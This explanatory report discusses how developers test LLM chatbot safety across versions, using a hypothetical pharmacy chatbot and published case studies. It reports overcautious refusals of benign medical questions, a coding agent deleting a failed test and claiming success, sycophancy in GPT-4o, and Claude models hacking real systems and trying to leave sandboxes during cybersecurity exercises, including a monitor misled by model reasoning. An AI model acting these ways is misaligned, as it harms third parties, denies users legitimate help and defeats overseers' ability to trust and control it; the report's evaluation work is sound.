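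The hard tests showed a larger improvement than production did for psychosis and emotional reliance. One likely reason is that OpenAI built those tests around cases its existing models had handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly on them. The company also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have improved most on the situations the guides describe.

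Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. The baseline in that comparison was an older model, so the result cannot confirm the reductions in the table. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of verdicts, while two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time. Because the experts disagreed this often, the difference between scores of 92% and 97% may depend on whose judgement the automated grader follows.

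OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. It also created a set of long conversations, selected as likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

OpenAI has since developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In 2026, it reported on a change meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses increased by 52% in tests about harming others and by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm. A 39% increase is only possible from a rate of 72% or lower, but GPT-5 had already scored 91% on the suicide and self-harm test of October 2025. The newer tests must therefore be different or harder, so the two results cannot show how much ChatGPT improved over the year.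 OpenAI had warned in October that its later measurements might not be comparable.

### When a test set becomes too easy

Developers call a test set saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. If one model fails two of 1,000 items and another fails five, the difference could easily be due to chance.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it had already begun to replace its standard tests of disallowed content with harder conversations from production. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the October update, reports that the August model's scores on the harder set ranged from 27% to 93%, which left plenty of room for improvement. That room can disappear quickly, since a single update seven weeks after the August version raised the score for emotional reliance from 51% to 98%.

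Keeping the older categories was also worthwhile. Twelve of the 13 scores rose, but the extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. The drop may be due to chance, but OpenAI would have missed it if it had tested only the areas it was trying to improve.

Anthropic reached the same point a few months later. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's 6,000 handwritten single-message prompts. The company therefore generated 140,000 harder ones, half harmful and half harmless. It made the harmful requests less explicit and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting.

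The new harmful requests were barely harder than the old ones. All four models Anthropic tested still responded safely more than 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.28% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.18%. This difference was statistically significant because there were so many prompts, but when Anthropic's staff read the responses, they found no meaningful difference in safety.

The harmless requests had a much larger effect. The table gives the share that each model refused in English, so lower is better.

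| Model | Handwritten prompts | Harder generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The ranking almost reversed. Sonnet 4.5 had looked excellent on the handwritten prompts, but it often treated a detailed explanation as a sign of deception. In one example, a medical student described a hospital placement at length before asking about the symptoms of chemical exposure, and Sonnet 4.5 refused. The handwritten set also covered explosives, where Opus 4.6 was more cautious, and this may explain some of the reversal. Even so, adding more prompts like the handwritten ones would probably not have revealed Sonnet's problem, because it depended on a style of request that was rare in that set.

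Anthropic's staff learned more about harmful requests by reviewing a much smaller set of about 700 responses to ambiguous requests, where they found differences that did not show in the overall scores. For instance, Opus 4.6 was more likely than Opus 4.5 to take a technical question at face value and give details before asking about its purpose.

By September 2026, Anthropic was mostly comparing closely related models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on the company's standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports slightly more harmful replies to single messages than Opus 5 gave, mainly about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model's results improved on biological weapons but worsened on surveillance and influence operations. Its mental health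 results were about the same.

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model's system card still has one section on safeguards and harmlessness and another on agents.

### Comparing versions after the tests change

Suppose the pharmacy chain's current chatbot responds safely to 98% of its old test items. The chain replaces the items with harder ones, and the next version scores 90%. The new version could be worse, or the score could have dropped only because the items are harder. To find out, the chain has to run both versions on both sets.

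| Version | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 98% | 84% |
| Next | 98% | 90% |

With these results, the next version is better on the harder items and no worse on the old ones. The apparent eight-percentage-point drop came entirely from changing the tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both run new tests on older models. OpenAI later ran its new mental health tests on the August model as a baseline for the October one. Anthropic reruns earlier models whenever it adds prompts, and warns that their scores therefore differ from those in previous system cards. Readers can compare models within the same set of results, but should not compare a score from February with one from the year before.

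To run both sets, the chain needs continued access to the old version, which it may lose if the company that supplies the language model withdraws it. If it cannot run the old version on new items, it can keep some old items in the new set and compare the two versions on those alone. It must also use the same grader for both versions, so it should save the old replies and, when the grader changes, grade them again with the new one.

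New test items taken only from the current version's failures would favour the next version when the two are compared, just as attacks collected against one model favour another. Evaluators should therefore draw new items from random conversations or from both versions' failures.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. If safety falls by 0.2 percentage points per release, every release may look "broadly comparable" to its predecessor, yet after ten releases the chatbot will be two points worse. Running a small, fixed set of items on every version would make the decline visible.

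### Failures that nobody flags

A conversation can become a test item only if someone notices it. When developers fix the failures their detector flags and then use the same detector to choose new tests, their scores improve on the problems it detects, but other problems are missing from both the log review and the tests. Randomly sampling conversations won't reveal those problems if the same detector also grades the tests.

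*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional detector that Anthropic uses. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation and report whether the user has asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

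On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another detector, so they don't count misuse that both missed. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Tests drawn only from conversations those methods flagged would have included no examples of that misuse.

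Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers would have many harmless conversations to read. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag about 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of flagged conversations would be harmful. The priority score helps reviewers decide where to start. Self-assessment may also repeat the model's mistakes, because a model that fails to recognise a harmful request when answering it may fail again when assessing the conversation. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests lists a model grading itself as a common fault. That criticism applies less here, because self-assessment is one of several layers and mainly checks for misuse by the user.

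Some harm is visible only across several conversations. For example, someone could ask the pharmacy's chatbot in ten separate chats how to buy a small amount of codeine, naming a different branch each time. To detect such harm, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, which can reveal patterns such as click farms (operations that generate fake online activity). The model also flags plainly harmful use that its instructions don't mention.

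Users cannot report failures they do not notice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Users may even enjoy a failure, such as the excessive flattery from the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

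Developers can estimate how many failures a detector misses by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot has 20,000 conversations in a week, 90 of which break a rule. The detector flags 300 conversations, including 50 of those 90. If pharmacists read 500 of the 19,700 unflagged conversations and find one failure, they would estimate that the detector missed about 39, close to the true figure of 40. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to about 220. Reading 5,000 and finding ten failures would narrow it to between roughly 20 and 70. The work is slow, but the unflagged failures are often the most useful new test items, because the existing tests and detectors are least likely to cover them.

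Sometimes no detector is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later search of conversations held without the filters, in which a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. With the filters off, the absence of alerts was not evidence that there had been no misuse, and staff could check later only because the company had kept the transcripts.

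Searches after the fact can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan of about 141,000 test transcripts missed another set of transcripts, in which it later found another incident.

### Missing conversations and missing users

Privacy rules keep many conversations out of the logs. OpenAI's replay study, for instance, left out business accounts and temporary chats, and Anthropic has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of a tool that helps these customers spot misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). A customer who found a failure this way could send the developer a general description, which testers could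 use to write a new test item without seeing the conversation.

Conversations missing from the log probably differ from those in it. If the pharmacy chain lets customers turn off logging, those asking about HIV medicine or emergency contraception may be the most likely to do so. The chain would then have few tests on those subjects, and a larger log would not help. It could ask pharmacists to write tests based on their experience at the counter, or invite some customers to share their conversations for testing.

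Logs also leave out people who have stopped using the chatbot. Suppose a tenth of the pharmacy's conversations are with parents asking about doses for children, and the chatbot needlessly refuses 40% of those questions. These refusals make up 4% of all conversations. If half the parents stop using the chatbot, the figure falls to about 2%, although the chatbot has not improved. The chain should keep its tests on children's doses at the original share, and ask people who stopped using the chatbot why.

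Attackers, by contrast, tend to stay and change their methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes persistent groups that continually test the company's safeguards and look for ways around them. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, but like the tactics that WildTeaming's researchers collected from chat logs, they can suggest new attacks to test. When a tactic disappears from the pharmacy's logs, the developers should keep it in the regression set. It may have disappeared only because they blocked it, and attackers may return to it if a later version lets it through.

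## Case reports: systems that passed their tests and then failed

When a failure gets past a company's tests, the company can work out which kind of test would have caught it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published analyses of this kind. Microsoft's testers had not found out what long, provocative conversations did to its chatbot. OpenAI's release tests did not measure flattery, and Anthropic had never tested its models in one particular combination of circumstances. Microsoft and OpenAI probably would not have caught their failures by running more tests of the kinds they already had. Anthropic's case is harder to judge because some of its existing tests had recorded the failures months before anyone noticed them.

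### Microsoft's Bing preview

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of people a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes extensive testing. Red teams began attacking GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and attacked the finished chatbot over many rounds before the preview. Other testers used it without hostile intent and looked for faults. Microsoft also automated part of the testing, with experts writing templates for conversations that could lead to harmful content, a program playing the user, and GPT-4 labelling the results. The account dates from April, so Microsoft may have added some of these measurements after the preview began.

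In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up. It also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone. *Bing Unbound* gives examples of such replies. The chatbot professed its love to a New York Times reporter and insisted that the reporter's marriage was unhappy, and it told a reporter from The Verge that it had spied on its developers through their webcams.

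Microsoft suggested two causes: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company also admitted it had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for social entertainment.

The tests therefore lacked long conversations with users who wanted to talk about the chatbot itself or about feelings. A red team could have run ten times as many short sessions without ever reaching a fifteenth question. Even a hundred long conversations about holiday plans might have revealed only the repetition, not the declarations of love. The thumbs-up rating didn't help because it reflected how people felt about the answers overall, and it could stay high while a few long sessions went badly wrong.

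Microsoft first responded by restricting use. About ten days into the preview, it limited each session to five exchanges and each user to 50 a day. Microsoft said in its *The new Bing & Edge* update on chat that the vast majority of people found their answers within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users asked for longer chats, and within a week Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60. It also said it would expand its measurement sets as the preview revealed new problems.

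A limit like this can be a sensible emergency measure, but it keeps long conversations out of the logs, so a developer who later wants to lift the limit has to create long test conversations some other way. It can also introduce a new danger. If the pharmacy chain ended every chat after five exchanges, the customer who had mentioned warfarin would have to start a new chat before asking about a sore back, and that chat would contain no mention of warfarin.

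Microsoft argued in its *The new Bing and Edge* post on the higher limits that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, and that finding them was the reason for the preview. That is a fair defence of having a pilot, since the preview revealed the problem within days, before general release. But Microsoft could have asked its own staff to chat for two hours, and it chose to run the pilot in more than 169 countries, with journalists among the users. The pharmacy chain could learn as much from a pilot in a few branches, with less harm if something went wrong.

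### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and tried to please them too much. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the update went through. The company ran offline evaluations, which use stored test inputs, on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

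The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against the good scores and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release reached all users on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could affect many conversations.

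Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI tested its model on the right inputs. Its A/B test used questions from real people, much like those who would use the model after release. But the test did not measure whether the replies were too agreeable. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and people may rate a reply highly because it flatters them.

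Training for the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, which pushed the model towards replies that users rated highly. Part of the A/B test therefore measured something close to what the training had encouraged, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was better in any other way. OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes together weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

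More users in the A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Suppose 52% of users prefer the sycophantic version. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the company cannot be sure that most users prefer it. With 100,000, the margin falls to 0.3 points and the preference is clear. Neither result shows whether the model encourages people to act on impulse.

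OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not turned any of this work into a test that could block a release. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and give feedback.

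A pharmacy chain could test its chatbot for sycophancy by asking the same question twice and changing only the customer's opinion. One version might read "I think it's fine to take my next dose early. Is it?" and the other "I'm worried about taking my next dose early. Is it safe?" If the advice on the dose differs, the chatbot is following the customer's opinion instead of the leaflet. A pharmacist, not the customer, has to judge the answers.

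### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's failures happened during testing, before the models involved had any contact with ordinary users. The company runs cybersecurity exercises to measure how well its models can hack. In one common type, called capture the flag, the model has to find hidden data on a fictional company's computers. In 2026 Anthropic discovered seven runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

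The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. The seven runs make up four incidents, each with a different model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three that the company found in July when it reviewed 141,006 runs. After finding the fourth in transcripts that this review had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found no other case as severe.

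Anthropic's separate tests of how its models behave had given little warning. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour Anthropic had rated in the system card as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better than most earlier Claude models'. The card did mention that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task. Anthropic had seen this type of behaviour before, but not at this severity.

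Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated and had no permitted solution. A model in that position has to either stop and accept failure or go beyond the exercise. The company reran parts of the incidents with small changes to find out what had mattered.

Mythos 5's problem was how it treated evidence that it was acting on a real system. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly done so in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic made the surroundings look more real, Mythos 5 wrote more often that they might be real, but its actions did not clearly change. It abandoned its original plan only when told outright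 that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed that the target was part of the exercise. In reruns, a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would not have revealed these effects.

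The position of an instruction also mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three steps since the reminder. Test items that state the rule right before the risky choice can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic built three simulated scenarios and added them to its standard pre-release testing. One is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted area. Another consists of coding tasks that a model cannot complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sealed test environment. The table shows, for some of the tested models, the share of runs in which each misbehaved.

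| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newer models that Anthropic compared with Mythos 5, did much better on both tests. The difference between their capture-the-flag results is small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from 150 runs. The models also ranked differently on the two tests. Sonnet 4.6 was among the better models in the capture-the-flag exercise but the worst at staying inside its environment, so Anthropic learned more from running both tests than it would have from doubling the runs of either one.

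The simulated scores poorly predict which models had real incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked a real target in four runs, yet it took severely harmful actions less often in the simulation than either of the newer models. It may have had more opportunities in the faulty environment, or the simulation may leave out whatever caused the attacks.

The remaining scenario imitates an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of Anthropic's released models repeated the attack in the simulation, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can detect at least one kind of badly behaved model, which makes the released models' results more informative. Developers of other test sets could also run them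 on a model version they know to be unsafe.

**Doubts about the simulations.** Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the company does not know how often a model in real use would face an impossible task with unclear limits. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic cannot tell how much of the newer models' behaviour comes from unconvincing simulations and how much would carry over to a real system.

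Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argue in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that evaluators should still count such behaviour as important evidence. AISI, a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in its own tests. In simulated versions of that incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

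Their argument that the problem exists is persuasive. Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as simulated during the real incident, so a model's statement that nothing is real cannot excuse its later actions. But the argument does not show that the 82% or 31% figures would hold in ordinary use, where people rarely ask a model to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely there.

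More well-designed exercises, each with a solution and clear limits, would not have tested what a model does when it ought to give up. The faulty exercises accidentally tested this, and the models failed. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January, and Anthropic found it in August. The exercises measured hacking skill, and the company generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It needed a person or program to check how the models had approached the tasks in tests it had already run.

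That check can also miss problems. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the company removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results. The reasoning had apparently led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real stakes, so using the same monitor to read more transcripts would have produced more false reassurance.

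Anthropic also had an earlier, weaker warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training tasks that taught the model to respect limits. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on the behaviour tests, but the difference was within the range the company had seen between past training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now regards leaving out the extra tasks as a mistake. Adding more items to the existing tests could have established that the difference was real, but not how much it would matter in a situation none of the tests contained.

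Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out changes to the exercises. Evaluators should confirm that each task has a solution, check that the environment is sealed, and monitor runs as they happen. They should write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. These changes should make accidents less likely, but they also remove the confusing conditions that exposed the problem. Anthropic therefore has to keep recreating those conditions in its simulated scenarios to learn how future models respond to them.

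### How much a case report can establish

One case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. UK AISI makes a similarly limited claim about its own incident, calling the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". A single case can also refute a developer's assumption that its tests cover every serious failure. Cases can become test items too, as Anthropic's incidents did.

Case reports are much less helpful for deciding which warning signs to act on. OpenAI's account makes the expert testers' doubts look important, but it covers only a release that went wrong. Suppose a company makes 20 updates, and its testers have vague doubts about seven, including the only one that fails. Blocking all seven would prevent the failure but also hold back six good updates. If the testers had doubts about the bad update alone, blocking it would hold back no good ones. OpenAI had released five major updates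 to GPT-4o in about a year, but its account does not include what testers thought of the others.

Published cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed. The Bing chatbot was talking to journalists, and the flattery reached hundreds of millions of people, so people noticed both failures. But two organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents had not detected anything when the company contacted them. A collection of case reports will therefore overrepresent dramatic failures compared with quiet ones, such as a chatbot giving slightly too high a dose. Companies also write most of these reports themselves and decide how much to disclose. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate its four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

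Explanations of an incident can change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed from their written output alone.

Anthropic also noted in the July report that the most recent of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. The company called this consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When it later reran that model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was mostly luck.

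Rerunning a case in this way is the best way to counter hindsight bias, because it can separate causes that occurred together. Microsoft could have tested its explanation by having testers hold long, friendly conversations and short, provocative ones. If conversations went wrong only when they were both long and provocative, both conditions were necessary. OpenAI could have tested its explanation by training versions of GPT-4o with one change removed at a time, though that would have been far more expensive.

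All three failures can be described as untested combinations: a long session with a provocative user, several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and an impossible task with mixed signs of realism. But there are so many possible combinations that almost any failure looks like an untested one afterwards, so this description alone doesn't show that developers should test more of them. Ten yes-or-no features of a conversation, such as whether it is long or whether the user is angry, produce 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen conversations can include every combination of any two features, but the developer has to think of the features first, and running each conversation once will miss failures that happen only occasionally.

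Case reports rarely give a failure rate, and those that do are hard to interpret. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. The second rate is about 5,000 times the first, mainly because AISI's runs all used one challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. The July review covered many exercises in which a model could have obtained internet access, including an unknown number in which nothing prompted it to leave the exercise. With only 43 runs, the 95% interval for the AISI rate is roughly 11% to 35%.

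A developer can fill some of these gaps in its own records by writing down every release decision, including the ones that go well. For each update, the pharmacy chain could note the test results, any doubts its pharmacists had, and what happened over the following month. After 20 updates, it would have a rough idea of how often those doubts came before a problem and how many good updates it would have delayed by acting on them.

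## Guidance and rules: what published documents ask at each gate

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all planned or added new tests after their failures. Published guidance is meant to tell developers in advance which tests they need. The documents largely agree on what to test before release. They offer less guidance on pilots, and they differ on whether a new version needs new tests or only a rerun of the old ones.

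### Advice and binding rules

The most detailed advice for a company like the pharmacy chain is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The Kit is voluntary guidance for companies that build applications on language models. It covers five risks: wrong or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that override an application's rules.

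OpenAI's guide to evaluation is also advice. So is *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop the most capable models. The table compares the general advice in the three documents.

| Question | IMDA | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should developers test before release? | The five risks, in the whole application and then in its parts | Typical, unusual and adversarial inputs | Intended use and attacks, on the model and the whole system |
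| What should they test in a pilot? | Problems that appear in realistic use | No specific advice | No specific advice |
| What triggers a new round? | A scheduled review, user feedback or a significant change | Every change | No specific advice |
| Must the contents change? | It depends on the trigger | Yes, the set should grow | No specific advice |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to document the work. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives those providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It asks for lighter evaluations at set points and for monitoring after release. Both apply to the company that supplies the pharmacy chain's language model, so they would not cover the chain's own instructions, search tool or filter.

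In the US, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a plan for later changes along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it tests each one as the plan describes. The FDA's guidance on writing these plans is advisory, but a plan is binding once authorised. The guidance recommends test data that represent the device's intended patients and are separate from the training data. Agreeing on the tests in advance makes it harder for a developer to choose easier ones after seeing a bad result.

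### Choosing the tests before release

IMDA recommends a test set that matches the application's purpose and covers the topics users will raise, including unusual ones. It should also include inputs from harmless and malicious users, both experienced and inexperienced. IMDA doesn't specify the proportions. The Frontier Model Forum says developers need to test both ordinary requests and attacks to find unintended harm as well as what attackers can do.

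The kinds of input worth testing can change between gates. In IMDA's example of a medical chatbot, it concludes that leaks and adversarial prompts may matter less because only staff use the chatbot. The pharmacy chain could reason the same way about its prototype, but not about a chatbot open to the public, so it would have to repeat the risk assessment at each gate before deciding which tests to run.

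OpenAI's guide is more specific about unusual inputs. Its list includes images, other languages, spelling mistakes, very short requests, long conversations and several questions in one message. A chain that worked through this list might think of photographs of pill packets before any customer sent one. It could then test how its system handles them before release, or block them until it had done so.

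**How many tests.** IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with additional edge cases where the risk is higher. These numbers are enough to find common faults. But if a chatbot passes 50 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on that topic could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper bound, by the rule of three). Few pharmacists would accept a chatbot that might be wrong 6% of the time about painkillers for people on warfarin. With 200 passes, the upper bound falls to 1.5%.

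One of IMDA's figures for rare failures is too low. The Kit states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. The correct number is about 92,000. At that failure rate, a developer running 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63% chance of seeing a failure.

IMDA also suggests using a language model to expand a small set of examples into a representative one. This can save experts time, but the larger set will mostly repeat the topics and assumptions of the original examples. If pharmacists wrote 50 questions and none mentioned pregnancy, 5,000 generated variants might not mention it either.

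Anthropic went further in an older guide for developers, advising them to "prioritize volume over quality" by using many questions with slightly less reliable automated grading rather than a few graded by hand. That is sensible for comparing two versions on common faults, but it suits rare failures less well because the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Anthropic also advised developers to match the real mix of tasks, which makes a large set much more useful.

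**Long conversations.** IMDA considers fixed test sets poorly suited to long conversations and recommends red teaming for them. Red teamers, unlike a fixed script, can react to each reply. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have standard tests with many rounds of conversation, and a developer can store a conversation up to the customer's latest message and regenerate the reply. If the pharmacy chain used only red teaming for long conversations, it would have no test to rerun on the next version and could not tell whether the warfarin fault had returned.

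**The pass mark.** IMDA tells developers to set the pass mark before testing, so they cannot move it to fit the results. They may adjust it afterwards if they document the evidence. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, IMDA recommends allowing no failures on the test set. Developers should fix each failure and test again until none remain.

A perfect score reached in this way is a regression result, and IMDA accepts that the application may still fail in unusual cases.

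For less serious failures, IMDA describes Litmus, a testing service run by Singapore's government technology agency. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, though agencies can change the pass mark. The technology agency reasons that most users will not try sophisticated attacks, and that no application can resist every highly creative attack. Any failure that could seriously mislead citizens still requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

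How strict a 95% pass mark is depends on the prompts in the set. Litmus's prompts simulate attempts to provoke bad answers, so a chatbot that fails 5% of them may fail far less often in ordinary use. On a representative sample, the same pass mark would be much too low for the pharmacy's chatbot, which breaks a rule in 0.45% of real conversations. A version 11 times worse could still pass.

IMDA also allows comparative pass marks, such as doing at least as well as a person, a similar application or the previous version. The pharmacy chain would find it hard to compare its chatbot fairly with a person, because customers may ask a chatbot different questions from those they ask at the counter. It would need pharmacists to answer the questions customers actually asked the chatbot, and other pharmacists to grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

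### Pilots and Utah's acne prescriptions

IMDA lists three ways to test realistic use: simulated users, pilots with small groups, and A/B tests. It recommends them because they can reveal problems that fixed tests and red teams miss, as NIST found when it compared field testing with written prompts. But IMDA's general advice does not specify how many users a pilot needs, which conversations people should review, or when a pilot should end.

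A medical pilot in Utah has specific rules for review. Nolla Health announced on October 5 that the state had authorised the pilot, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The company's AI system can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers topical treatments, which patients apply to the skin.

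*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physicians review an AI system's decisions in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments.

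The table applies the rule of three to the first two stages. It assumes that the physician finds no errors and that errors occur independently.

| Patients reviewed without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of seeing no errors if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

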